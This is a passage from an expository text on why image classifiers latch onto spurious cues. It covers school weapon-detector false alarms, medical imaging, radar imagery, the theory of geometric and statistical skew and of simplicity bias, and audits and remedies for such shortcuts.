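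The finding about the hand may reflect a spurious cue. People hold guns in characteristic ways, so a network trained on pictures of armed people could learn to treat the pose as evidence of a gun. But a false alarm alone does not establish a spurious cue. A shiny object sticking out of a fist can look like part of a pistol, in which case the object causes the mistake, not its surroundings. Gaus and colleagues deliberately produced errors of this kind by packing bags with L-shaped metal brackets designed to resemble guns. Their best detector flagged a threat in 11.5% of these bags, probably because of the brackets' shape.

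Investigators could test the explanations by filming the same student in the same place and light holding a chip bag, a phone and then nothing, and by changing the pose while keeping the object the same. If the alerts depended on the pose regardless of what the student held, the pose would be a cue. To show that the cue carried over from training, they would also have to find that the pose predicted guns in Omnilert's training data but not at the school. No published account describes such a test, or how the inspector general's office determined what had set off the alert.

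The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias". Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes race played a part. The Banner reports that the software looks only at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender, but a network can respond to skin color in an image without receiving race as a separate input. Comparing false alarms for students with different skin tones, in the same poses and light, would provide better evidence.

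The published alert figures are not enough to determine how accurate the software is. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the original flags led to such a call. The students' lawsuit cites the inspector general's report to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that some of those alerts were for replica weapons or for objects that deserved a closer look.

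Guns in schools are so rare that most alarms would be false even with a very good detector. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require knowing how many harmless objects the software examined without flagging them, and calculating a miss rate would require guns that the testers knew about. A student hurt in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to spot the attacker's handgun and that the company did not adequately disclose how detection is limited by camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of a weapon is visible. A court has not ruled on these claims. If the system did miss the gun, a poor camera view would be a simpler explanation than a spurious cue.

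A more accurate detector would have prevented the alert at Kenwood, but reviewers took just two minutes to see that there was no threat. The police came because the cancellation did not reach the principal in time. The inspector general found that someone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message, and couldn't verify that staff had received the promised in-person training because there were no attendance logs. A drill in which officials canceled an alert and then checked what everyone else did might have found both problems, while testing the software on labeled pictures would have found neither.

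The four students sued on November 17, 2026. According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), they claim that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They are seeking damages and a court order to stop the schools and police from using Omnilert until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and training staff.

### A Wi-Fi detector in Pennsylvania

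Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried Wi-AI, a weapons detector from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns it associates with a concealed weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that during the trial the system often confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school turned Wi-AI off, will get its money back and still uses its walk-through detector.

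CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the school was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". This could mean that the network carried over a spurious cue. Walls, doors and crowds also affect radio waves, so a network might learn patterns specific to one entrance and fail at another. But the signals may not distinguish a metal bottle from a gun well enough, in which case the system would confuse them everywhere. Having one person carry the same bottle and replica gun through several entrances would help separate these explanations, but neither the company nor the school has published such a test.

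The trial was useful because staff learned about the false alarms before the school depended on the system. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI its main security system, but Superintendent Mark Holtzman said the result was "not near 95%". That target was also a poor one, because even a system with 95% accuracy could have been unusable. If 1,000 unarmed students arrive in the morning and the system is wrong about 5% of them, it raises 50 false alarms. A system that never raises an alarm would be 100% accurate that morning, but it would never detect a gun.

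A school therefore needs separate figures for false alarms and missed weapons. A detector with fewer false alarms can miss more weapons, as happened in Gaus and colleagues' test with the metal brackets. The detector with the fewest false alarms (5%) found 40.5% of the real threats, while their best detector found 81%.

Ordinary school days can supply the first figure but almost never the second, so testers have to stage the weapons. They then face the same problem as the Duke researchers. If volunteers carry replica guns through an empty entrance on a weekend, and the unarmed examples come from crowds of students on weekdays, a network can tell the two apart by the crowd rather than the guns. To prevent this, the same volunteers should walk through the same entrance at the same busy times, with and without a replica.

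## Why training picks up cues that fail elsewhere

A network that tells crowded entrances from empty ones instead of finding guns would have the same fault as the COVID-19 detectors. In both cases, the way developers collected training examples linked the label to something other than what the model was meant to detect. The cases so far differ in how that link arose and in whether an experiment showed that a model used it.

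| Cue | How it entered the data | In the new environment | Did an experiment isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, in pneumonia X-rays | Researchers pooled hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia | A third hospital lacked the link | Yes, by varying only the gap between the rates |
| Markers and patient position, in COVID-19 X-rays | Sick and healthy patients came from different sources | Some cues vanished, others remained | Partly, by editing a few X-rays |
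| Hospital signature, in tumor slides | Some traits were more common at some hospitals | Other hospitals lacked the link | Partly, by keeping hospitals separate in training and testing |
| Source of the scan, in baggage X-rays | Every labeled threat was in a staged bag | Every checkpoint bag is real | No, but a perfect score on real bags suggests it |
| Ground, in MSTAR radar images | The ground differed slightly from vehicle to vehicle | Researchers swapped in other ground | Yes, by that swap |
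| Background, in camera-trap pictures | Each camera sees its own mix of species | New cameras have other backgrounds | No |
| Calendar dates, in crop maps | The labels came from one country | The same crops grow on other dates | Partly, but mistimed images also change how crops look |
| Chest drain, in X-rays of collapsed lungs | Doctors had already treated most of the patients | Untreated patients have no drain | Partly, since confidence rose with a drain even in patients without the disease |
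| Viewing angle, in newer radar images | Ten of 40 vehicle types had no training images from 60° | Those ten types appeared at 60° | Yes, by also training without any 60° images |

The hospital, the X-ray markers, the slide signatures and the baggage scans became cues because developers pooled data from sources where the label was more common in some than in others. Developers can break the link between source and label by taking the same share of positive cases from each source, without visiting a new place.

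Rebalancing is harder when the data come from one place, as in the MSTAR dataset. If every image of a vehicle shows the same patch of ground, there are no other backgrounds to rebalance with, so someone has to record the vehicle elsewhere.

Treatment and workflow leave cues that other institutions share, so testing a classifier at another institution may not reveal that it relies on them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the pictures don't show, in which case the most accurate classifier on those pictures has to use the ink. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will be used before anyone has drawn the ink.

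A sensor leaves traces across the whole image, including the target, so the traces often provide a cue and change the target's appearance at the same time. The experiment with compression settings separated these two effects by showing that the same traces did serious harm only when the researchers correlated them with the label.

### When the core feature would have been enough

In the invented tank example, a classifier that ignored the mud would have been less accurate on images like those it was trained on. The pneumonia networks were in a similar position, because the hospital where an image was taken predicted pneumonia better than the appearance of the lungs did. It is harder to explain why a network uses a cue it doesn't need. On MSTAR, a network given little but the vehicle did almost as well as one given the whole image, yet networks trained on whole images rely on the ground.

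*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers rely on a spurious cue in tasks designed to be easy. The core feature always determines the label and has the same distribution in every environment. Within each class, the cue is independent of the core feature. The cue takes only two values in training, and the model receives the cue and the core feature as separate inputs. Each condition rules out a more obvious reason for relying on the cue.

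The simplest such task has four kinds of example: tanks with and without mud, and other scenes with and without mud. Suppose every tank has a shape score of 1 and everything else has −1. A maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples, gives the mud no weight. This holds even if 99% of the tanks stand on mud, because the margin depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore looked for what this task leaves out, and found two things.

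### Geometric skew

Some real examples of a class are clearer than others. In another invented example, s is the shape score, and m is 1 if there is mud and −1 if there isn't. The classifier computes ws + vm and reports a tank if the result is positive. The maximum-margin classifier uses the weights w and v with the smallest w² + v² that give a result of at least 1 for every tank and at most −1 for everything else.

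Most of the tanks stand on mud. There are many of these photographs, and the hardest shows a tank half hidden by trees, with a shape score of 0.5. Only a few tanks stand elsewhere, and the hardest of those has a shape score of 2. The scenes without tanks mirror this: most have no mud and scores of −0.5 or lower, and a few have mud and scores of −2 or lower. The weights must then satisfy two conditions:

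0.5w + v ≥ 1 (the hardest tank on mud)

2w − v ≥ 1 (the hardest tank without mud)

A classifier that uses only shape needs w = 2, so w² + v² = 4. The solution with the smallest w² + v² is w = 0.8 and v = 0.6, which gives 1. The margin is 1/√(w² + v²), so using the mud doubles it from 0.5 to 1. Both classifiers get every training photograph right, but for a half-hidden tank without mud, the one that uses mud computes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2 and misses the tank.

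The cue helps because the classifier can use it for the hard cases in the large group and needs shape only for the small group, where the cases are easier. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew. They found support for it in two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects), where a linear classifier needed larger weights to fit more images. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples, but did not prove it.

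They also proved approximate limits on the cue's weight. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the small group using the core feature, divided by the size needed to fit all the data the same way. If the cue is always 1 or −1, its weight lies roughly between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the tank example r is 0.25, so the limits are 0 and 3, which is too wide a range to be useful. The limits are more useful when r is close to 0 or 1. When almost no examples contradict the cue, r approaches 0 and the cue's weight is at least about 1. Reversing the cue then lowers a correct score of 1 by at least about 2, which makes the prediction wrong. When r is close to 1, the cue gets almost no weight.

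To test the theory, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, adding a cue linked to the label. As they strengthened that link in training, the classifier's accuracy with the cue reversed fell steadily. In a less artificial test, they drew a line in a class-related color on CIFAR-10 pictures. A deep network lost roughly 10% or more of its accuracy when the relation between color and class changed.

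### Statistical skew

The other reason training picks up these cues involves the number of examples. Developers train most classifiers by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce errors. On the four-point task, gradient descent would reach the maximum-margin classifier only in the limit of infinite training time.

At the start of training, every example influences the weights equally. If mud agrees with the label 95% of the time, the influence toward using mud is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, nearly as strong as the influence of 1 toward using shape, which always agrees with the label. As the classifier improves, the examples it gets right influence the weights less and less, so later corrections are slow.

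For one common kind of error measure, the exponential loss, Nagarajan and colleagues derived the weights exactly. Let p be the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and t the training time. If both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, then:

core weight = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

cue weight = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

With p = 0.95, these formulas give:

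| Training time | Core weight | Cue weight | Cue weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

Training never removes the cue's weight, which levels off at 1.47. The core weight keeps growing, but so slowly that 10,000 times more training only lowers the ratio of cue weight to core weight from 0.37 to 0.11. If the cue agreed with the label just 60% of the time, the ratio would already be 0.04 at time 100.

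In this small example the cue never outweighs the core feature, so reversing the cue causes no errors by itself. It can cause errors when the target is also less clear: at time 100, the classifier would miss a tank without mud if the tank's shape score were 0.3 instead of 1.

To test whether this happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They made two copies of each image, one with the cue matching the label and one with the cue contradicting it, then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for each contradicting one. Duplication changes the proportions of the examples but not where they lie. For both digits and CIFAR-10 objects, networks trained on the unbalanced data relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced data. This is good evidence that unequal numbers alone can cause reliance on a cue.

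The researchers also proved that linear classifiers don't rely on the cue in these easy tasks when both skews are absent. Deep networks, and classifiers trained on harder tasks, can fail in other ways.

### A preference for simple features

A spurious cue is usually easier to use than the core feature, although the two are equally easy to use in Nagarajan and colleagues' theory. For example, a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray is easier to recognize than pneumonia.

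*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. One piece is enough for a simple feature, but on a complex feature the two classes alternate in several bands, so the boundary needs several pieces.

One experiment used images made of two stacked pictures. Images in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and images in the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four kinds of deep network reached 100% accuracy by using only the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change their answers, although one of these networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone.

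The preference for simple features can reduce accuracy even on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy and many complex features that each allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%. Networks trained with it scored about 94% to 95%, and dropped to chance when the researchers scrambled it. These networks relied on the less accurate feature, so a cue's usefulness can't fully explain why training selects it.

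Two common remedies did not help. Combining several networks failed because they all used the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on slightly altered inputs chosen to fool it, also left the complex features unused.

These datasets are artificial, and real features rarely differ so cleanly in complexity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because it is hard to define a feature in general. They define features formally and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues' claim that spurious cues tend to be the simple ones remains a hypothesis. It is plausible for markers, borders and stain colors, but less clearly so for the subtle ground texture in radar images.

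### Models that agree at home and differ elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training environments. If some of those models use the core feature and others use a cue, developers can't distinguish them by testing on that data, and which one they get depends on small accidents of training.

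If the problem is underspecification, two models trained in the same way should fail differently. In the surgical ink case, they should fail in the same way, because every accurate model has to use the cue.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on 287 photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test photographs, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but very different ones for the new type.

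That experiment shows that models respond differently to a new camera, which need not involve a cue. A test with text comes closer to showing reliance on one. The researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well on the usual test. They then measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women and compared this with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so reliance on this shortcut depended partly on chance.

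Underspecification explains why several models are possible, but not why training so often picks one that uses a cue. The two skews and the preference for simple features help explain this.

### Features that predict nothing

All these explanations depend on the cue predicting the label in the training data. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that another important cause of failure is that networks also learn background features unrelated to the label.

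Training picks up these cues because of how a network's units work. A common type of unit, called ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. During training, each unit comes to respond mainly to one class, and an example changes a unit's weights only if the unit responds to it.

Suppose a unit responds to 90% of tank pictures and 10% of the others, and the grass has an average brightness of 0.5 in both groups. When the unit responds, tank pictures push its weight on grass up and the others push it down. With equal numbers of each, the net push is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the unit learns to respond to grass even though grass brightness doesn't help identify tanks. In a linear network, every unit responds to every picture, so the pushes cancel.

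The extra weight on grass does little harm in the training environment, but where the grass looks very different, it can push the unit's input below zero. The unit then outputs zero, so the network also loses the information about shape that the unit carried. Zhang and colleagues proved that this effect can give a ReLU network with one hidden layer a large error in a new environment even when it has almost no error in the training environment.

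Zhang and colleagues' evidence from larger networks is weaker. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and other models that cope well with new kinds of images. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data. On new versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did even worse on camera-trap pictures. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious cues can't explain the copies' lower robustness, since a cue in the original's representations should affect both the original and its copy.

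The argument isn't decisive, because the copies learned to match the originals only on the training images. Many networks could do that and still behave differently on other images, so we would expect much the same result from underspecification.

An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues also fits both explanations. They tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. A network trained on these pictures lost roughly 20% or more of its accuracy when every test picture was green. They attributed this loss to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two color channels. Feature contamination could explain the loss without any such correlation.

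### Which explanation fits which case

The extra information that the hospital supplied is enough to explain the results for the pneumonia X-rays and for most of the genetic traits in tumor slides that became much harder to predict once the hospitals were separate. The artificial pneumonia groups also allow a check on feature contamination. When both training hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well at a third hospital as at those two, so features unrelated to the label seem to have done little harm there, though the third hospital had few cases.

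In the training data for the COVID-19 detectors and the baggage scanner, an image's source predicted its label perfectly. No example contradicted this cue, so r in the geometric theory is zero and the cue should receive a large weight. Relying on the disease or the weapon could not have fit the training labels any better than relying on the source. The classifiers may have used markers and image noise because these were simpler, but the experiments did not compare how easy the features were to learn.

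The ground in MSTAR is the best candidate for an explanation based on the two skews, because the vehicle alone is nearly enough to classify the image. A preference for texture over shape could explain the classifier's use of the ground equally well, and Shaya's masking tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

Camelyon17 fits underspecification best, because accuracy at the test hospital depended heavily on the random seed. Feature contamination is a better candidate where the environment could not have predicted the label, as with the sarcoma slides that all came from one laboratory, or the COVID-19 detector trained on a single X-ray machine. But the target's own appearance also changed in both of these cases, which is a simpler explanation.

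### General remedies as tests

Each explanation suggests a remedy, so whether that remedy works is evidence about the explanation. The baseline is ordinary training (empirical risk minimization), which pools all the data and minimizes the average error.

Invariant risk minimization looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. If a cue such as mud matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, its best weight differs between them, and the method should learn to leave it out. The method can't work if the cue is equally reliable in all training environments, as a chest drain might be.

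Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimization, gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that this method assumes developers know which group each training example belongs to. If the groups separate examples that match the cue from those that contradict it, the method counters the statistical skew. It should do less to counter the geometric skew, because giving an example more weight doesn't change the example's position.

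Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods on seven image datasets, using a common set of tests called DomainBed. They held out each environment in turn, chose the settings by random search and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average percentage accuracy in the held-out environments. For the last column, they chose the settings using data from the held-out environment.

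| Method | All seven datasets | Camera traps | Colored digits | Colored digits, settings chosen on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Worst-group training | 65.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

None of the other eight methods beat ordinary training's average by more than one point. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the methods tested on WILDS had a significant advantage over ordinary training either.

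Spurious cues may still be important despite this result. Several of the datasets test whether a network trained on some styles of picture, such as photographs, can recognize the same things in others, such as cartoons. The change is mostly in appearance, which a method for removing cues can't be expected to fix. DomainBed also treated each environment as a single group in worst-group training, so it gave no extra weight specifically to the examples that contradicted a cue.

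The colored digits are the exception, because their designers built in a cue. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and only 10% in the third, while the digit's shape predicts the label imperfectly in all three. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for the third environment separately. Ordinary training scored 21.1%, invariant risk minimization 21.5% and worst-group training 21.2%. Following color alone would score 10%, so all three methods relied heavily on it. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so better results are possible when the problem is a known cue of this kind.

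The last column of the table suggests that invariant risk minimization failed because of how the researchers chose its settings. The method can avoid using color, and it did much better when they chose the settings with data from the held-out environment. When they used data from the training environments, as is usual, they favored settings that relied on color, because color predicts the label there.

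In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) offer a more general explanation, conjecturing that a method's success depends mostly on how it balances fitting the training data against keeping the model simple. They recommend adding a complexity penalty to ordinary training and choosing its strength by holding out one training environment at a time. In DomainBed, however, ordinary training scored 63.8% when its settings were chosen this way and 67.0% when they were chosen with an ordinary validation set. Most of that difference came from the colored digits.

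In last-layer retraining, developers keep the features a network has learned and retrain only its final layer on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. This can't help if the network ignored the core feature altogether, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The method did work on the satellite images of land use, which suggests that the network there had learned useful features but weighted them badly, although the gain could also come from the more balanced data in general.

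### Repairing one cue can strengthen another

Most tests of these remedies involve a single cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested them with two. Each image showed a car pasted onto a background, with a second object beside it. The network had to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. In training, the background and the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the car's type 95% of the time.

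The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when one or both cues did not match the car, compared with their accuracy on data like the training data. The second column lists the cues that the researchers had labeled for the remedy to use.

| Training | Labeled cues | Background contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
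| Worst-group | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Worst-group | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When the researchers labeled only one cue, both methods reduced reliance on it and increased reliance on the other. This would be expected if training uses whatever helps predict the label, because once the background stops helping, the object is the next easiest cue to use.

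The objection has limits, because even with one cue labeled, both remedies reduced the loss on the hardest pictures, where both cues contradicted the car. So a partial remedy can make a network worse in one new place and better in another, depending on which cues change there.

When both cues were labeled, worst-group training, which adjusted the whole network, reduced the largest loss to 16.4 points, while retraining the last layer left it at 45.2. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in the features and not only in how the last layer weights them.

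Li and colleagues also tried methods that guess the cue labels from a partly trained network. These methods often reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other, because networks learn the cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time. After the second pass, they matched the background less often and the object more often, so the guessed labels depended on when the researchers stopped training.

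Their own method alters each known cue separately, trains a different last layer for each kind of alteration and combines these layers. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Developers don't need to label the cue in each picture, but they need to know which kinds of cue to alter.

### Why more data need not help

According to Zhang and colleagues, pretraining on more varied data has been the most effective general remedy so far. They conjecture, from preliminary evidence, that this pretraining keeps irrelevant features but represents them more linearly, so that they interfere less with the core features.

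More data helps only if it includes enough examples that contradict the cue. Collecting ten times as many photographs with the same proportion of muddy tanks would not change the statistical skew, and would not by itself remove the geometric skew. Sometimes the same cue also appears in the wider world. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to ImageNet's test pictures, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

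Much of that fall probably wasn't due to the carton cue, because the network's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. The watermark also covers part of the picture, which may explain some of the fall. Pictures of cartons give clearer evidence of the cue, because ResNet-50 recognized 40 percentage points more of them with the watermark added.

Training on more data weakened the cue but did not remove it. Versions of CLIP trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images still recognized cartons 12 to 16 percentage points more often when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some of those versions.

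Pretraining can also weaken one cue and strengthen another. In one comparison, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images did much better than an ImageNet-trained model on drawings and other renditions of objects. But with only its last layer trained on ImageNet, it lost 10.4 points when the researchers swapped in backgrounds from other classes, while the ImageNet model lost 5.4. Training the whole pretrained model on ImageNet reduced the loss to 4.4 points, so the result depends on both the pretraining data and how developers adapt the model.

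The results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. Some pretrained pathology models nearly closed the gap between hospitals on Camelyon17, but pretraining on satellite or radar images gave no clear advantage in new places.

Grisi and colleagues' experiment with hospital signatures suggests that the difference arises partly because the harm a cue does after pretraining depends on how strongly the later labeled examples associate it with the label.

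## Tests that need no data from the new place

A hospital or scanner signature does the most harm when it correlates with the label in the training data, and a team can check for such correlations before it has any images from the new place. The table lists five tests in a suggested order. The early tests show which cues a model could use, and the last shows whether the model uses a particular one.

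| Test | Work required | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the source from the image | One more training run | The source is easy to identify | Cues that are the same at every source |
| Tabulate label rates by source | Counting | One label comes mostly from one source | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Hide the target | Target outlines and one or more training runs | High accuracy without the target | Cues within the target |
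| Hold out whole environments | One training run per environment | Accuracy falls in the held-out environment | Cues that all the environments share |
| Change one suspected cue | Image editing, but no training | The output changes with the cue | Cues that nobody thought to change |

### Predicting the source and counting labels

A classifier can use the source as a shortcut only if the source is identifiable from the image and helps predict the label. The first two tests check these conditions separately.

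A team can test whether images reveal their source by training its usual classifier to predict the source. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes this test for breast X-rays. The pretrained network, preprocessing and other settings stay unchanged, so the result applies to the images as the actual detector receives them.

Most collections do badly on this test. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network almost always identified which of four public collections an X-ray came from, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Because high scores are normal, it helps to find out where the signature comes from, for example by predicting the source from patient records alone. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) reports that classifiers identified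 the site of a brain scan with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each site) of 0.81 to 1.00. Predicting the site from age, sex and diagnosis gave only 0.22, but using the outline of the head alone gave 0.73 to 0.86. Matching the brightness and contrast of the scans would therefore leave much of the signature in place.

Comparing a pretrained model with an untrained one is also useful. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applies the same source classifier to a pretrained brain-scan model, an untrained one and the raw image. The site was detectable even in a degraded version of the image, so finding it in a pretrained model's features doesn't show that pretraining put it there.

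A low score can also mislead. Developers often harmonize scans, adjusting them so that those from different scanners look alike, and then check whether a source classifier trained on the original scans still works. After one harmonization method, such a classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 0.25, but a new one trained on the adjusted scans reached 0.77. The method had changed the scanner signature without removing it, so a team needs to retrain the source classifier whenever it changes the images.

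Counting labels by source takes minutes if someone has kept a record of the sources. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) describes a public collection of brain scans in which 1,229 of the 1,416 training images without a tumor, and 391 of the 400 test images without one, came from a single source. The images with tumors came mainly from other sources. A classifier that recognized that single source could therefore label 98% of the tumor-free test images correctly without using any information about the brain.

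The same audit found that 569 of the 1,600 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, so even the internal accuracy was probably too high.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes G-AUDIT, a program that extends this kind of check to other recorded attributes, such as the imaging device. It estimates how useful each attribute could be as a shortcut before anyone trains a model. Its developers treat the results as hypotheses for further testing, which seems right, because a model may ignore an available shortcut.

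If label rates differ between sources, the team can equalize them by leaving out some images. It can also widen the gap, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia, and see whether internal accuracy rises. Equalizing the rates doesn't remove cues within each source, such as chest drains, which could predict a collapsed lung at every hospital.

### Hiding the target

A background-only test can find cues that no one recorded. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 retinal photographs from the Chákṣu collection. The target was the lungs in the X-rays and, in the photographs, the optic disc, which doctors examine for signs of glaucoma.

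Sourget and colleagues made five versions of each dataset. One had the full images. Two had the target removed, either along its outline or with a rectangle around it. The other two kept only the area inside the outline or the rectangle. The rectangles are needed because a hole shaped like a lung still shows the lung's shape. The researchers trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

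Chest X-rays did badly on this test. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), networks trained and tested on the same version of the images had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93, even when a rectangle hid the lungs. The lowest AUC with the rectangle was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the surroundings contained more information than those facts. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden identified only 2 of the 35 findings that were present.

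As with the radar images whose vehicles were hidden, these scores show only that a cue is available. A network that sees only the surroundings has to learn from them, but a network given the full image might not use the cue.

A more direct test of which parts of an image a classifier uses is to train it on full images and hide parts of them only in testing. Sourget and colleagues' networks, trained on full images, did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible for all five findings. With only the outlined lungs visible, their scores for three findings were close to chance or below it.

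This is strong evidence that the networks relied on something outside the lungs, but some of what they used may have been medically relevant, because the heart lies between the lungs and effusion collects at their edges. Scores rose considerably when the images showed the whole rectangle instead of just the outlined lungs. The training images had no large black areas, so the black areas in the test images may also have lowered the scores.

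A test on the NIH collection also suggests that surroundings are only part of the problem. On its full images, networks trained on images without the lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, and networks trained on only the outlined lungs did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. Networks trained on full images had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72. The comparison favors the networks trained on full images, since the others were tested on a kind of image they weren't trained on, but even the favored networks did much worse than on PadChest.

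The glaucoma networks' AUCs did not clearly show a shortcut in the background. The AUC was 0.68 with full images and 0.78 with only the outlined disc. It fell to 0.58 when the disc was missing and to 0.44 when a rectangle hid it. But a saliency map for one picture showed that the edges of the eye also affected the output. Those edges look different in pictures from each of the collection's three cameras, so the networks may still have used them as a shortcut.

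Masking also can't reveal a misleading cue within the target. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC of the network trained only on discs to 1.0. That network had apparently learned to treat a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone is not one. The full-image network may rely on size less, because size stands out more when everything around the disc is black.

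### Holding out whole environments

Teams often evaluate a model by cross-validation, dividing the data into several parts and testing on each part once. If they pool images from all scanners before dividing them, every training set includes images from the scanner used in testing. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) points out that this overlap can hide errors, even though it is not leakage in the strict sense because no test label enters training.

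Alternatively, the team can leave out one whole environment at a time, as map makers hold out whole blocks of land. This requires a training run for each environment. The team must also choose the model's settings without using the held-out data, or the result will be too favorable.

A fall in accuracy isn't enough to identify the cause, but the pattern of losses can help. It did with the tumor slides, where accuracy held up for traits that are clearly visible in the tissue.

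If accuracy doesn't fall, that is evidence that the classifier will work in places like the held-out ones. But a team with four hospitals gets only four results, and the new hospital may differ from all four in a way that they don't differ from each other.

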